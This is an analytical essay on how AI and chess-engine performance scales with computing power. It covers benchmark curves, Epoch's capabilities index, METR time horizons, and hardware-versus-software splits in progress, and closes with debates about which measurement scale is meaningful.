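| 1,000 times as much | 0.088 | 1.778 |

One doubling of computing power lowers the total loss by only 1.3% but removes 10% of the reducible part. Each further doubling removes about 10% of the reducible loss that remains, so reducible loss follows a power law in computing power. The absolute reduction shrinks from 0.024 for the first doubling to less than 0.010 for the tenth.

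The irreducible term is hard to measure because no model's loss has come close enough to it. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the DeepMind data in 2024, they put it at 1.82, and by their formula doubling computing power removes about 12% of the reducible loss. The formula assumes that the supply of fresh text grows with the model. The weather models that had to reuse their training records show what can happen when the supply runs short.

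### Why test scores follow an S-shaped curve

Most tests mark an answer right or wrong, and a long answer can fail at any token. If an answer is k tokens long and the average loss on those tokens is ℓ, the chance of producing exactly that answer is e^(−kℓ). Halving the loss repeatedly gives the following results.

| Loss summed over the answer | Chance of producing it |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2% |
| 2 | 14% |
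| 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.25 | 78% |
| 0.125 | 88% |

The loss falls smoothly, but the score rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. Someone who looks only at the score might think the model suddenly acquired the skill.

This calculation predicts the right shape of progress but far too slow a pace. If the loss on test answers fell by 10% per doubling, each halving would take a hundredfold increase in compute, and going from 2% to 88% would take a factor of nearly ten billion. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, finds that benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, tend to saturate within one to three years, which is far too little time for compute to grow that much. The loss on test answers must therefore fall much faster than the loss on ordinary text. One likely reason is that developers train models specifically to solve problems,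 while little of the ordinary text over which loss is averaged requires problem-solving.

Researchers usually describe test scores with a logistic curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − d)))

A is the model's ability, d is the difficulty of the test and s is the steepness of the curve. This has the same form as the Elo formula, with the test in place of the opponent. If ability rises with the logarithm of compute, each doubling multiplies the odds of success by the same factor.

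For example, suppose a model's score on a test rises from 10% to 90% when compute increases tenfold. The odds of a correct answer rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81, or about 3.75 per doubling. Starting from 10%, successive doublings raise the score to 29%, 61%, 85% and 96%. The second doubling adds 32 percentage points and the fourth adds 10, although both multiply the odds by the same factor.

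A test that mixes easy and hard questions has a wider curve, because models master the easy questions first. Test designers often mix them so that their tests stay useful for longer.

### More computing power for each answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, so developers can increase search compute by letting them write more tokens. OpenAI introduced o1, one of the first such models, in September 2024 and published a graph of its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Accuracy rose in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of the computing power spent on answering. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the line is probably the middle of an S-shaped curve.

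Repeated attempts can produce the same kind of curve. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and a reliable check can identify a correct answer. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and almost 100% after 1,000. In practice, a model often repeats the same mistake, and many problems have no reliable way to check whether an answer is correct.

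OpenAI's o1 showed smaller gains. It solved 74% of the AIME problems with one attempt each and 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts. Those 64 attempts amount to six doublings of compute, which added only about 1.5 percentage points each on average. Using a trained scoring program to choose from 1,000 attempts raised the result to 93%, but part of that gain came from the better selection method.

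OpenAI sells some of its newer models in a Pro version that uses more computing power on each answer. Epoch AI rates both the standard and Pro versions on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Standard version | Pro version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
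| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

The best models gain about 14 points a year on this index, so the Pro versions were roughly six to eleven weeks ahead. If they used ten times as much search compute, each doubling added 0.5 to 0.9 points. OpenAI doesn't publish the ratio, and the error margins of the two versions overlap in every pair. The comparison also starts from models that already reason at length, so it can't measure how much the first few thousand tokens of reasoning add.

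### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI jointly estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and steepness, using the logistic formula. Models that have taken some of the same tests link older benchmarks to newer ones, so the index can continue after any single benchmark saturates.

For example, two small models, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, are rated 138.8 and 142.0 in Epoch AI's data. They scored 8% and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, so the odds of success rose about 2.7-fold across a gap of about three points. If the whole curve were that steep, going from 10% to 90% would take about 14 points, or a year of progress at the frontier. Two models are far too few to measure the curve properly, but the result is in line with how long benchmarks usually last.

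Like Elo, the index has no maximum, and only differences between scores have meaning. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Unlike an Elo difference, a ten-point lead doesn't correspond to fixed odds, because scores rise more steeply with capability on some benchmarks than on others.

The record score has risen in close to a straight line since the first reasoning models appeared, from 136.6 in September 2024 to 162.5 in June 2026. Epoch AI puts the trend at 14 points a year, and had earlier estimated about 15 points a year after April 2024.

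Meanwhile, inputs grew exponentially. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and that spending on compute is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, roughly estimates that effective compute is growing fifteenfold a year. Dividing 14 points by the number of doublings therefore gives very different returns depending on which growth rate is used.

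| Input | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Index points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing capacity | 2.6-fold | 1.4 | 10 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold | 1.6 | 9 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold | 2.0 | 7 |
| Effective compute | 15-fold | 3.9 | 3.6 |

The first three figures, like Felten's graph of chess ratings, include the effect of better programs, so they overstate what more hardware alone would add. Companies also use much of their computing power to serve customers rather than to train models.

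#### Changes of pace

Scores have risen in a straight line while inputs grew exponentially, much as chess ratings did, but the slope has changed. Epoch AI finds that models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its last major model without reasoning, in February 2025, the trend line for reasoning models was already about 8 points higher. That is more than a year of progress at the old rate. As with learned weather models, a new method changed the relation between computing power and results.

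The pace may have changed again in late 2026. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives OpenAI's model a score of 166, close to the trend. In *The Epoch Brief* that November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a record 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's trend for earlier models implied about 168 by then, and 174 is just inside the top of its 90% range.

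The comparison is also less reliable than it looks because Epoch AI had changed its statistical method a week earlier. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents the change as a way to get better-justified error margins. The treatment of perfect scores can affect the results, as indicated by the title of a post by Tim H (2026), *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. On a logistic curve, only infinite ability produces a score of exactly 100%, so a perfect score has to be replaced with a slightly lower one. Using 99% implies odds of 99 to 1, while 99.9% implies 999 to 1. The strongest models get perfect scores most often, so their ratings could depend most on this choice.

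A single index also hides differences between fields. Lee reports that Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167. High scores don't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

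### How long a task models can complete

METR measures a model's ability in units of human working time. It records how long skilled people take to complete tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. Longer tasks are usually harder, so a model's success rate falls as task length increases. METR fits a curve to this relationship, and the model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

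METR fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of task length. For a model with time horizon h and a task that takes people time t,

odds of success = (h / t)^s

where s describes how quickly success falls with length. If s were 1, a model with a four-hour horizon would have odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, on a one-hour task.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

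The formula for a task has the same form as the formula for the odds in a game between two players, with the horizon h in place of playing strength. The logarithm of the horizon therefore corresponds to an Elo rating, and each doubling of the horizon should add a fixed number of points on Epoch AI's index. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that one doubling matched about five points. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points while the horizon doubled almost six times, which is about four points per doubling.

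If five index points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, an index that rises by 14 points a year implies a time horizon that doubles every 130 days. This is almost exactly METR's figure for the period since 2023, though METR's figure since 2024 is shorter. The straight line on Epoch AI's graph and the exponential curve on METR's can therefore describe the same progress.

With effective compute growing fifteenfold a year, METR's doubling times imply

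time horizon ∝ (effective compute)^0.7 to 1.05

A doubling of effective compute would then lengthen the horizon by about 60% to 110%. For comparison, the exponent for playing strength was 0.55 in Connect Four and about 1.3 in Hex. The similarity doesn't mean these quantities measure the same thing, and the growth rate of effective compute is a rough estimate.

The two measures are also only loosely related. Epoch AI finds that growth in its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. If the horizon were simply the index on another scale, the two accelerations should match in size and date. Some disagreement is to be expected, though, because the measures cover different tasks and the exact timing of such a change is hard to determine.

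#### The limit of METR's tasks

METR's tracker listed a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. METR also said its June results for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust.

METR's test can saturate for the same reason other benchmarks do. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs to see the model fail enough tasks. If the model completes nearly all the tasks, the estimate depends on a few long ones and on extending the fitted curve beyond the data. Models with horizons of 20 hours and 100 hours might then get almost the same results. METR's figures from 2026 therefore can't show whether the doubling time has shortened further.

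Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to make because someone has to find and pay skilled people to work on each one for days or weeks. A few unusual tasks can also distort the result.

### IQ points per tenfold increase in compute

One 2026 argument gives a rough estimate, in IQ points, of the returns to computing power. When psychologists model each test question separately, the chance of a correct answer follows a logistic curve, and test-takers with a 10% chance and a 90% chance typically differ by about 50 IQ points. AI models' scores on a benchmark rise from 10% to 90% with roughly a tenfold increase in effective compute. Equating the two ranges gives about 50 IQ points per tenfold increase in effective compute, or 15 per doubling.

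The author calls this a guess and gives a range of 25 to 100 points. At the central figure, going from IQ 100 to IQ 1000 would take 18 orders of magnitude of effective compute, which might run into physical limits. Even so, the author thinks a 100-point lead would win almost any contest that depends on intelligence, and at recent rates of progress, gaining 100 points would take about two years.

Other evidence suggests lower numbers. Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project gives models IQ test questions that it keeps offline, so the answers are unlikely to be in the training data. The best scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. If effective compute grew about tenfold a year, each tenfold increase also added 15 to 20 points. The author treats this figure as a lower bound because AI systems have uneven abilities and their weakest areas lower the total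 score.

Redwood Research estimates that a tenfold increase in computing power adds about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability within a profession, with a very large margin of error. That would be 18 points on the IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points. The estimate assumes that some of the increase is used to run three times as many copies of the system, each 25% faster. Using all of it to improve ability should add more.

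Part of Redwood Research's evidence comes from exams that people also take. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 1.2 standard deviations on the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools, and by 0.5 on the SAT, a general university entrance exam. Redwood guesses that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5. Comparisons based on human brain size suggest 2 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase, and a rough reading of AlphaGo Zero's training curve suggests 2 to 4. These methods differ too much to establish precisely how much capability a given increase in compute adds.

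#### Does test design produce the pattern?

One reader objected that the curves reflect how people design tests. Nobody publishes a test that current models can already pass, and designers choose questions that models will not master too quickly. Once a model does well, its score has little room left to rise. On this view, the curves would look much the same however fast AI was improving.

The author replied that the choice of scale still matters. The curves are roughly symmetrical and similar in width when plotted against the logarithm of compute. If they were plotted against compute itself, they would be lopsided, and later tests would have far wider curves than earlier ones. The logarithm therefore gives the simpler description, but this doesn't settle whether it is the right measure of intelligence.

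The objection is right about the S-shape. Any score that starts near 0% and ends near 100% has to flatten at both ends, so the shape alone isn't evidence about returns to computing power. The similar widths are better evidence, but test designers could produce those too if they always aimed for tests that would last a year or two. While compute grows at a steady rate, tests that last a similar time have similar widths on the logarithmic scale.

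A better test would give the same unpublished questions to people and to many models whose training compute is known. Researchers could then compare the width of each question's curve in IQ points with its width in orders of magnitude of compute. The argument's author proposes this experiment but found no sign that anyone had carried it out properly. The figure of 50 IQ points rests on comparing single questions for people with whole benchmarks for AI. Benchmarks mix questions of different difficulty, which widens their curves, so a fair comparison might give a higher figure.

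## How much progress came from faster machines and how much from better programs

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) holds hardware fixed when modelling a rapid takeoff, because a self-improving AI system could rewrite its programs long before it had new chips. If most past progress came from faster machines, that progress is a poor guide to what such a system could achieve through software alone.

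Grace suggests that if programs reliably become twice as good every six months to five years, an intelligence explosion might take roughly that long. Superhuman AI researchers could shorten that time.

### Grace's estimate for chess

Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over the four decades to 2013. Grace estimated how much of this came from faster machines and credited the rest to better programs. The estimates were very noisy but consistent with an even split.

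The share of progress that came from faster machines depends heavily on the gain per doubling. With Felten's doubling time of 18 months, faster machines would explain the whole rise at Belle's 77 points per doubling and 80% of it at 60 points. They would explain half at only about 38 points, which is below the programmers' rule.

Comparing programs on equal hardware avoids this problem. Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006, was about 200 points weaker than Rybka 4.1 on the same machine. By 2013 Komodo was 256 points ahead of Rybka 1.1, a gain of roughly 37 points a year. But nearly all of this progress came in a single jump in 2008, so Grace doubted that the rate applied to earlier decades.

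That jump also shows how easily the effects of faster machines and better programs get mixed up. On the Swedish list, the new Rybka 3 took the lead just as the association switched to faster computers. Two other lists, whose hardware stayed the same, also jumped, but by roughly 120 points less. That difference is about the same as the average program's gain from the new machines on the Swedish list.

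Grace found a similar split for Go and for several kinds of physics simulation. Across the six areas in the study, better algorithms typically added 50 to 100% as much as better hardware, or a third to a half of the total.

### A new program on old machines

A more direct method is to run a program from one period on hardware from another. For *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke simulated 10,000 matches in which Stockfish 8 played slower versions of itself and a series of older programs. To imitate a slower computer, hippke limited the number of positions Stockfish could examine, then used old benchmark results to match each limit to a real machine, with an error of perhaps 20% in computing power.

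Stockfish 8 reached 2850 points, Kasparov's level, at 68 million instructions per second. A 100 MHz 486 processor from 1994 runs about 70 million. Deep Blue, by contrast, had 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips.

Stockfish 8 still held around 3,000 points on home hardware of about 1997. hippke puts it at that level with about half the computing power of a 200 MHz Pentium. This figure is less certain than the one for 2,850 points, because elsewhere in the post hippke writes that Stockfish drops below 3,000 on a much faster machine.

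The gap is a hardware overhang, meaning that the available hardware could support much stronger performance than current programs achieve. At its widest, the overhang in chess was slightly more than ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude of computing power. It was smaller in the 1980s because the machines were too slow for even a very good program to achieve much.

The experiment probably overstates what programmers in 1994 could have achieved with better ideas alone. hippke gave Stockfish the same memory at every speed, which may be unrealistic for the oldest machines. Stockfish's developers also tested their changes on modern computers, so some of its advantage as a program came from faster hardware.

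### An old program on new machines

In July 2021 Paul Christiano asked for the opposite test as well, offering a prize of up to $10,000 in his post *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* He wanted to separate three sources of progress: better programs, bigger computers, and programs better adapted to bigger computers. The third includes methods that are useless on a slow machine but excellent on a fast one.

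He proposed two matches. In the first, the old program runs on the hardware of its own time, and the experimenter cuts the new program's computing power until the two play equally well. In the second, the new program runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter increases the old program's computing power until it catches up.

Suppose the new program could match the old one's performance with only 1% of the old hardware, while the old program would need 10,000 times the new hardware to match the new one. Better programs would then be worth a factor of 100 on old machines and 10,000 on new ones, and the difference would come from how well each program is adapted to the hardware. Typical measurements fall in between, depending on the machine the researchers use.

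hippke took up the request using Rebel 6, a 1990s version of Schröder's program. In a first run against Stockfish 14, Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which showed only that the gap was enormous. hippke then rented a server and played another 1,911 games, this time against Stockfish 13, at about 17.5 million positions per move. Rebel drew 18 and won none, which put it 941 points behind, with an error of 63.

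Stockfish 13 had a rating of 3630 at this speed, so Rebel's rating on modern hardware was about 2689. Rebel's rating on a 90 MHz Pentium had been 2415. Hardware about 200 times as fast therefore added 274 points, or 23% of the 1,215-point gap between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish 13 on modern hardware. hippke credited the other 77% to better programs.

The two ratings come from different lists, so the split is less exact than it looks. The share from hardware falls to 16% if Rebel's old rating was 100 points too low compared with the newer list, and rises to 28% if it was 100 points too high. Stockfish 13 also scores positions with a neural network, and training it took more computing power than anyone writing chess programs in the 1990s could have afforded. Christiano had wanted to exclude knowledge gained this way, or at least measure its effect.

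The split is more even when measured in computing power. hippke found that Stockfish 13 could match Rebel on modern hardware with about 1/800 of the thinking time. Better programs therefore contributed a factor of 800 and faster machines a factor of 200, so better programs account for about 56% of the doublings. Their share of the Elo points is larger because Rebel gained only about 36 points from each doubling of speed.

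#### Testing for adaptation

hippke also compared Stockfish 3 with Stockfish 13, which came out about eight years later. Home computers became about eight times as fast over that period. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times as much computing power gained it 189 points, which is half of the gap on an independent rating list and 30% of the gap when the versions played each other.

This pair also provides a small version of Christiano's two-way test. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13, while Stockfish 13 could match Stockfish 3 with about 1/27 of the positions. These factors are almost the same, so there is little sign that the newer version was adapted to faster machines. But the second figure comes from only ten games, and an eightfold increase in speed may be too small for adaptation to matter much.

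Neural networks are a clearer case. On modern hardware, programs such as Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of the AlphaZero approach, can beat conventional programs. On a 1990s machine, however, Leela needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 points, and the larger networks may not run at all. A programmer in 1995 would have had little reason to prefer neural networks.

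hippke concluded that no single percentage describes the split. By these estimates, hardware accounts for about half of the Elo gains over ten years but only about 22% over 25 years, because each further doubling of speed adds fewer points.

### Estimates for language models

Researchers usually measure software progress in language models by how much less training compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance. "Software" here includes better training data. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency had improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or roughly threefold a year.

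Other estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of three- to sixtyfold. Ho reviewed the evidence again in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, where the error margins of the published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. His own best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

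The estimates vary partly because data is scarce. Companies often don't publish how much computing power they used, and benchmarks saturate too quickly to provide a long record. Some researchers choose a fixed score and track how much training compute models needed to reach it, but they may have only a handful of models for each score. This method has sometimes produced implausible figures of 30,000-fold a year or more.

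Statistical models need less data but make stronger assumptions. The 2024 study assumed that every company had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill pointed out that this is false and could seriously distort the result, and Ho accepts that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. None of the estimates fully captures improvements in the later stages of training, which produced the reasoning models.

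How efficiently a model runs also matters, because it determines how many AI researchers a given amount of hardware can support. Tadepalli uses an estimate, inferred from prices, that the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell 3.2-fold a year. Combining this with three estimates for training gives an efficiency gain of 2.5-fold a year.

### Improvements that need large computers

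Many of these studies treat a software improvement as a fixed multiplier, so a method that halves the compute needed for a small model should also halve it for a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found it fails for the most important improvement of the period.

Researchers compared transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older type that reads text one token at a time. They trained both at several sizes and measured how quickly the loss fell as compute increased. The reducible loss followed a power law for both types, with a steeper slope for transformers.

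If reducible loss falls in proportion to 1/C^p for the old network and 1/C^q for the new one, where C is training compute, then

efficiency gain ∝ C^(q/p − 1)

When p and q are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If q is 40% larger than p, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.5. The same invention would then give a modest improvement to a researcher who trained only small models and a much larger one to a company with a large budget.

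In the experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Smaller changes to the transformer since 2017 hardly affected the slope. All the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, including the transformer, together gave only a 7.9-fold gain on small models. Adding published estimates for improvements they didn't test brings the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

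They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the trend value for notable models in 2023. The top models that year used more.

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that are the same at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The gains in the top two rows grow with scale and together make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. For models trained with 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than a decade of hardware progress.

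The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, so small errors in the slopes can change the total greatly. The conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a total of 6,930-fold, about twice the revised figure. The share that depends on scale is more reliable than the total, since it is close to 90% in both versions. That share may be too low, because Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts networks, which use only part of the network for each token, as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites later work in which that gain also grows with scale.

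An earlier and smaller study, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), also supports this. In it, three improvements that work at any scale made a small language model about 3.5 times as efficient. Published estimates of the transformer's efficiency gain at large scale are 10- to 50-fold.

Because efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose a company trains ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers without changing the method. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the gap widens with scale. If the baseline were ordinary transformers, Gundlach and colleagues would count a constant twofold gain, and therefore no progress over time.

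#### Old methods with new data

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran the same kind of crossing experiment for language models that hippke ran for chess. They combined training methods from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, trained a model from scratch with each combination, and scored it on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient.

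Millidge (2025) had already argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data was the main source of improvement. The experiment supports this for small models, but Patel and Han caution that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text as well. The largest training runs now use more than 10^26 operations, at least ten million times as many as the experiment used.

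Separate gains also don't simply multiply. Newer data and newer methods together improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, although their separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to 44-fold. Gundlach and colleagues likewise measured a 7.9-fold gain from a combination of improvements that should have given 21.7-fold. An estimate that multiplies the gains from individual inventions will therefore be too high.

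### The split for language models

The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Comparing this figure with the efficiency estimates gives the share of doublings in effective compute that comes from software.

| Source of the estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Share from software |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models only | 1.57-fold | 22% |
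| Gundlach and colleagues, at growing scale | 2.1-fold | 32% |
| Tadepalli, pooled estimate | 2.5-fold | 36% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 3-fold | 41% |
| *From AGI to ASI* | about 6-fold | 53% |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 59% |

An even split, as in chess, is within this range, but the evidence doesn't establish it. Better chips also explain only part of the growth in compute. *From AGI to ASI* puts growth in computing power per dollar at about 1.5-fold a year, so most of the growth in compute came from companies spending more.

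#### If computing power stopped growing

All these percentages describe a period when computing power was growing quickly. For a self-improving system with fixed hardware, the relevant rate is how fast software would improve at a constant scale. Forethought calculates, using figures from the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, that efficiency doubled about every 7 months at the frontier, where scale was growing, but only about every 13 months at a fixed 10^18 operations. Even the slower rate depends almost entirely on the switch to transformers, which can happen only once.

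*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. With fixed compute, progress would eventually stop, however good the algorithms became. The paper adds that researchers with fixed compute might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

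Forethought also gives a reason to expect faster progress. If larger computers make new kinds of improvement possible, a system starting with far more hardware than today's companies have might find many improvements that nobody could have discovered or used before. Past rates would then be a poor guide in either direction. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the previous year although training compute grew little, which is hard to explain if scale accounts for nearly all progress. Better data more likely explains that improvement than methods that need larger computers.

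## How the choice of scale changes the answer

By hippke's estimates, better programs contributed 77% of the progress in chess when it is measured in Elo points, and 56% when it is measured in doublings of computing power. The two estimates differ only because of the unit. A change of unit can also turn a straight line into an exponential curve, so calling progress in chess "linear" means little without stating the unit.

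### From rating points to a power law

Suppose every doubling of computing power, C, adds g points to a program's rating, which starts at R₀ with computing power C₀. The rating is then

R = R₀ + g · log₂(C / C₀)

Playing strength is 10^(R/400), so

playing strength ∝ C^(g / (400 · log₁₀ 2)) ≈ C^(0.0083g)

Logarithmic returns in Elo points are therefore a power law in playing strength, and the gain per doubling sets the exponent.

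| Gain per doubling | Example | Exponent | Playing strength after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Stockfish 8 at its highest speeds | 0.20 | 4 times |
| 70 | top of the programmers' rule | 0.58 | 56 times |
| 120 | Christiano's game of random numbers | 1.00 | 1,000 times |
| 150 | training compute in Hex | 1.25 | 5,600 times |

When each doubling of computing power adds 120 Elo points, the odds of winning grow in proportion to computing power. When it adds fewer, the odds grow more slowly than computing power, so returns diminish even on the scale that makes progress look exponential over time. Over twelve doublings, the exponent relating Houdini's odds of winning to computing power fell from 2.5 to 0.65. Its returns were increasing at first, when the exponent was above 1, and diminishing by the end, when it was below 1.

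The exponent also depends on what counts as one contest. *Elo Win Probability Calculator* (Labelle, 2016) shows that playing best-of-three matches instead of single games multiplies a small rating difference by about 1.5, and best-of-five by nearly 1.9, because the weaker side is less likely to win a longer match by luck. Ignoring draws, a program that gains 70 points per doubling in single games would gain about 132 in best-of-five matches while playing the same moves. Its exponent would rise from 0.58 to 1.10, turning diminishing returns into increasing ones.

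### Felten and his critics

Felten's case against an intelligence explosion relied on chess ratings rising in a straight line. In his second post for Princeton CITP, he called Elo "the natural measure" of chess skill. Some readers objected that a steady rise in Elo is really exponential growth in quality. Felten agreed in a reply on CITP's blog that anyone can exponentiate a measure that grows linearly, or take the logarithm of one that grows exponentially. He preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide.

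Go officials chose a scale based on handicaps instead. The European Go Database describes a system, in official use since 1998, in which 100 points equal one grade and one grade equals one handicap stone. Near the bottom of the scale, a player has a 37.8% chance of beating an opponent 100 points stronger. Near the top, the chance is 19.3%. The same 100 points are therefore worth about 87 Elo points for beginners and 248 for the best players. The Irish Go Association's *Ranking System* explains that players use the difference in rank to decide how many free moves the weaker one should get. Because official scales reflect what organisers need, such as a way to set fair handicaps in Go, the chess federation's choice is weak evidence about the true measure of skill.

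Another reader, Sami Liedes, argued that neither scale is natural because we can only put players in order, so any number attached to the order is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was "arguably correct for chess" but said other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the share of images a program labels wrongly. Another reply pointed out that error rates have a limit too, and that programs solve the easy cases first. A pupil who gets 75% on a maths test is not necessarily 50% better at maths than one who gets 50%.

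Liedes's claim is too strong. Chess results also show how often each player wins, and the Elo formula makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong. If A beats B in 80% of games and B beats C in 80%, the formula predicts that A will beat C in 94.1%. Labelle notes that a rival formula, based on the normal distribution, predicts 95.4%. Enough games could show which formula is more accurate, but they couldn't show whether Elo or playing strength is the better scale, because the two always make the same predictions.

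A commenter on Boing Boing's *Critical perspectives on the Singularity from eminent computer scientist Ed Felten* (2018) proposed measuring a skill level by how many people reach it or how much training it takes, rather than by results. In rock climbing, the commenter's example, tens of millions of people climb but perhaps fewer than a hundred manage the top grade. By that measure, equal steps in grade correspond to exponential increases in difficulty, and the commenter thought chess ratings were similar. Another commenter replied that the number of players at each rating may follow from how the system awards points. Training effort avoids that problem, but it measures how hard a skill is for humans to acquire, which may have little to do with how hard it is for machines.

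### Output in the same units as input

Progress that slows on one measure always speeds up on some other. Grace described this problem in 2013, writing that as a chess program gets faster, its search depth grows logarithmically, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially and its rating grows linearly.

The example's general point is right, but its horizontal axis changes partway through. Depth grows logarithmically with speed, but the number of positions grows exponentially, and the rating linearly, with the number of doublings in speed. Plotted against doublings, depth and rating are both straight lines.

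Grace's proposal to measure output in the same units as input removes the need to choose between Elo and playing strength. Suppose a better program gains 140 Elo points, and doubling the computing power gains 70. In Elo points, the improvement equals 140/70, or two doublings. In playing strength, the improvement multiplies the odds by 2.24 and each doubling multiplies them by 1.5, so the improvement again equals two doublings. Any other scale that keeps programs in the same order would give the same answer, because the comparison measures only how much extra computing power the old program needs to match the better one.

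Measuring an improvement as an equivalent increase in computing power doesn't show how much the improvement matters. A model that is ten times as efficient as its predecessor has the equivalent of ten times the computing power, but as Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, this doesn't make it ten times as capable.

### Does general capability have a scale at all?

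Lewis argues that researchers can rank AI systems but can't say how far apart they are. Measuring those gaps would require an interval scale, on which every unit is the same size, as with degrees Celsius. Statements such as "twice as good" also require a true zero.

In games, playing strength has both properties. A player with zero strength always loses, and doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of beating any opponent. This is close to what people mean by being good at a game. Lewis has doubts even about games, because the best chess programs would never lose to a human, yet few people would call them infinitely better. Most tasks outside games have no opponent. A model that outscores another on programming tests 99.9% of the time has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but it isn't a thousand times better at programming.

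The intervals on the Epoch Capabilities Index come from the logistic curve that Epoch AI uses to turn benchmark scores into ability. Lewis cites a comparison in which a straight line with its ends cut off fitted the scores about equally well. He thinks the choice of curve affects the overall trend only modestly. He worries more that people design new benchmarks to separate the models available at the time, so the measure changes along with the models.

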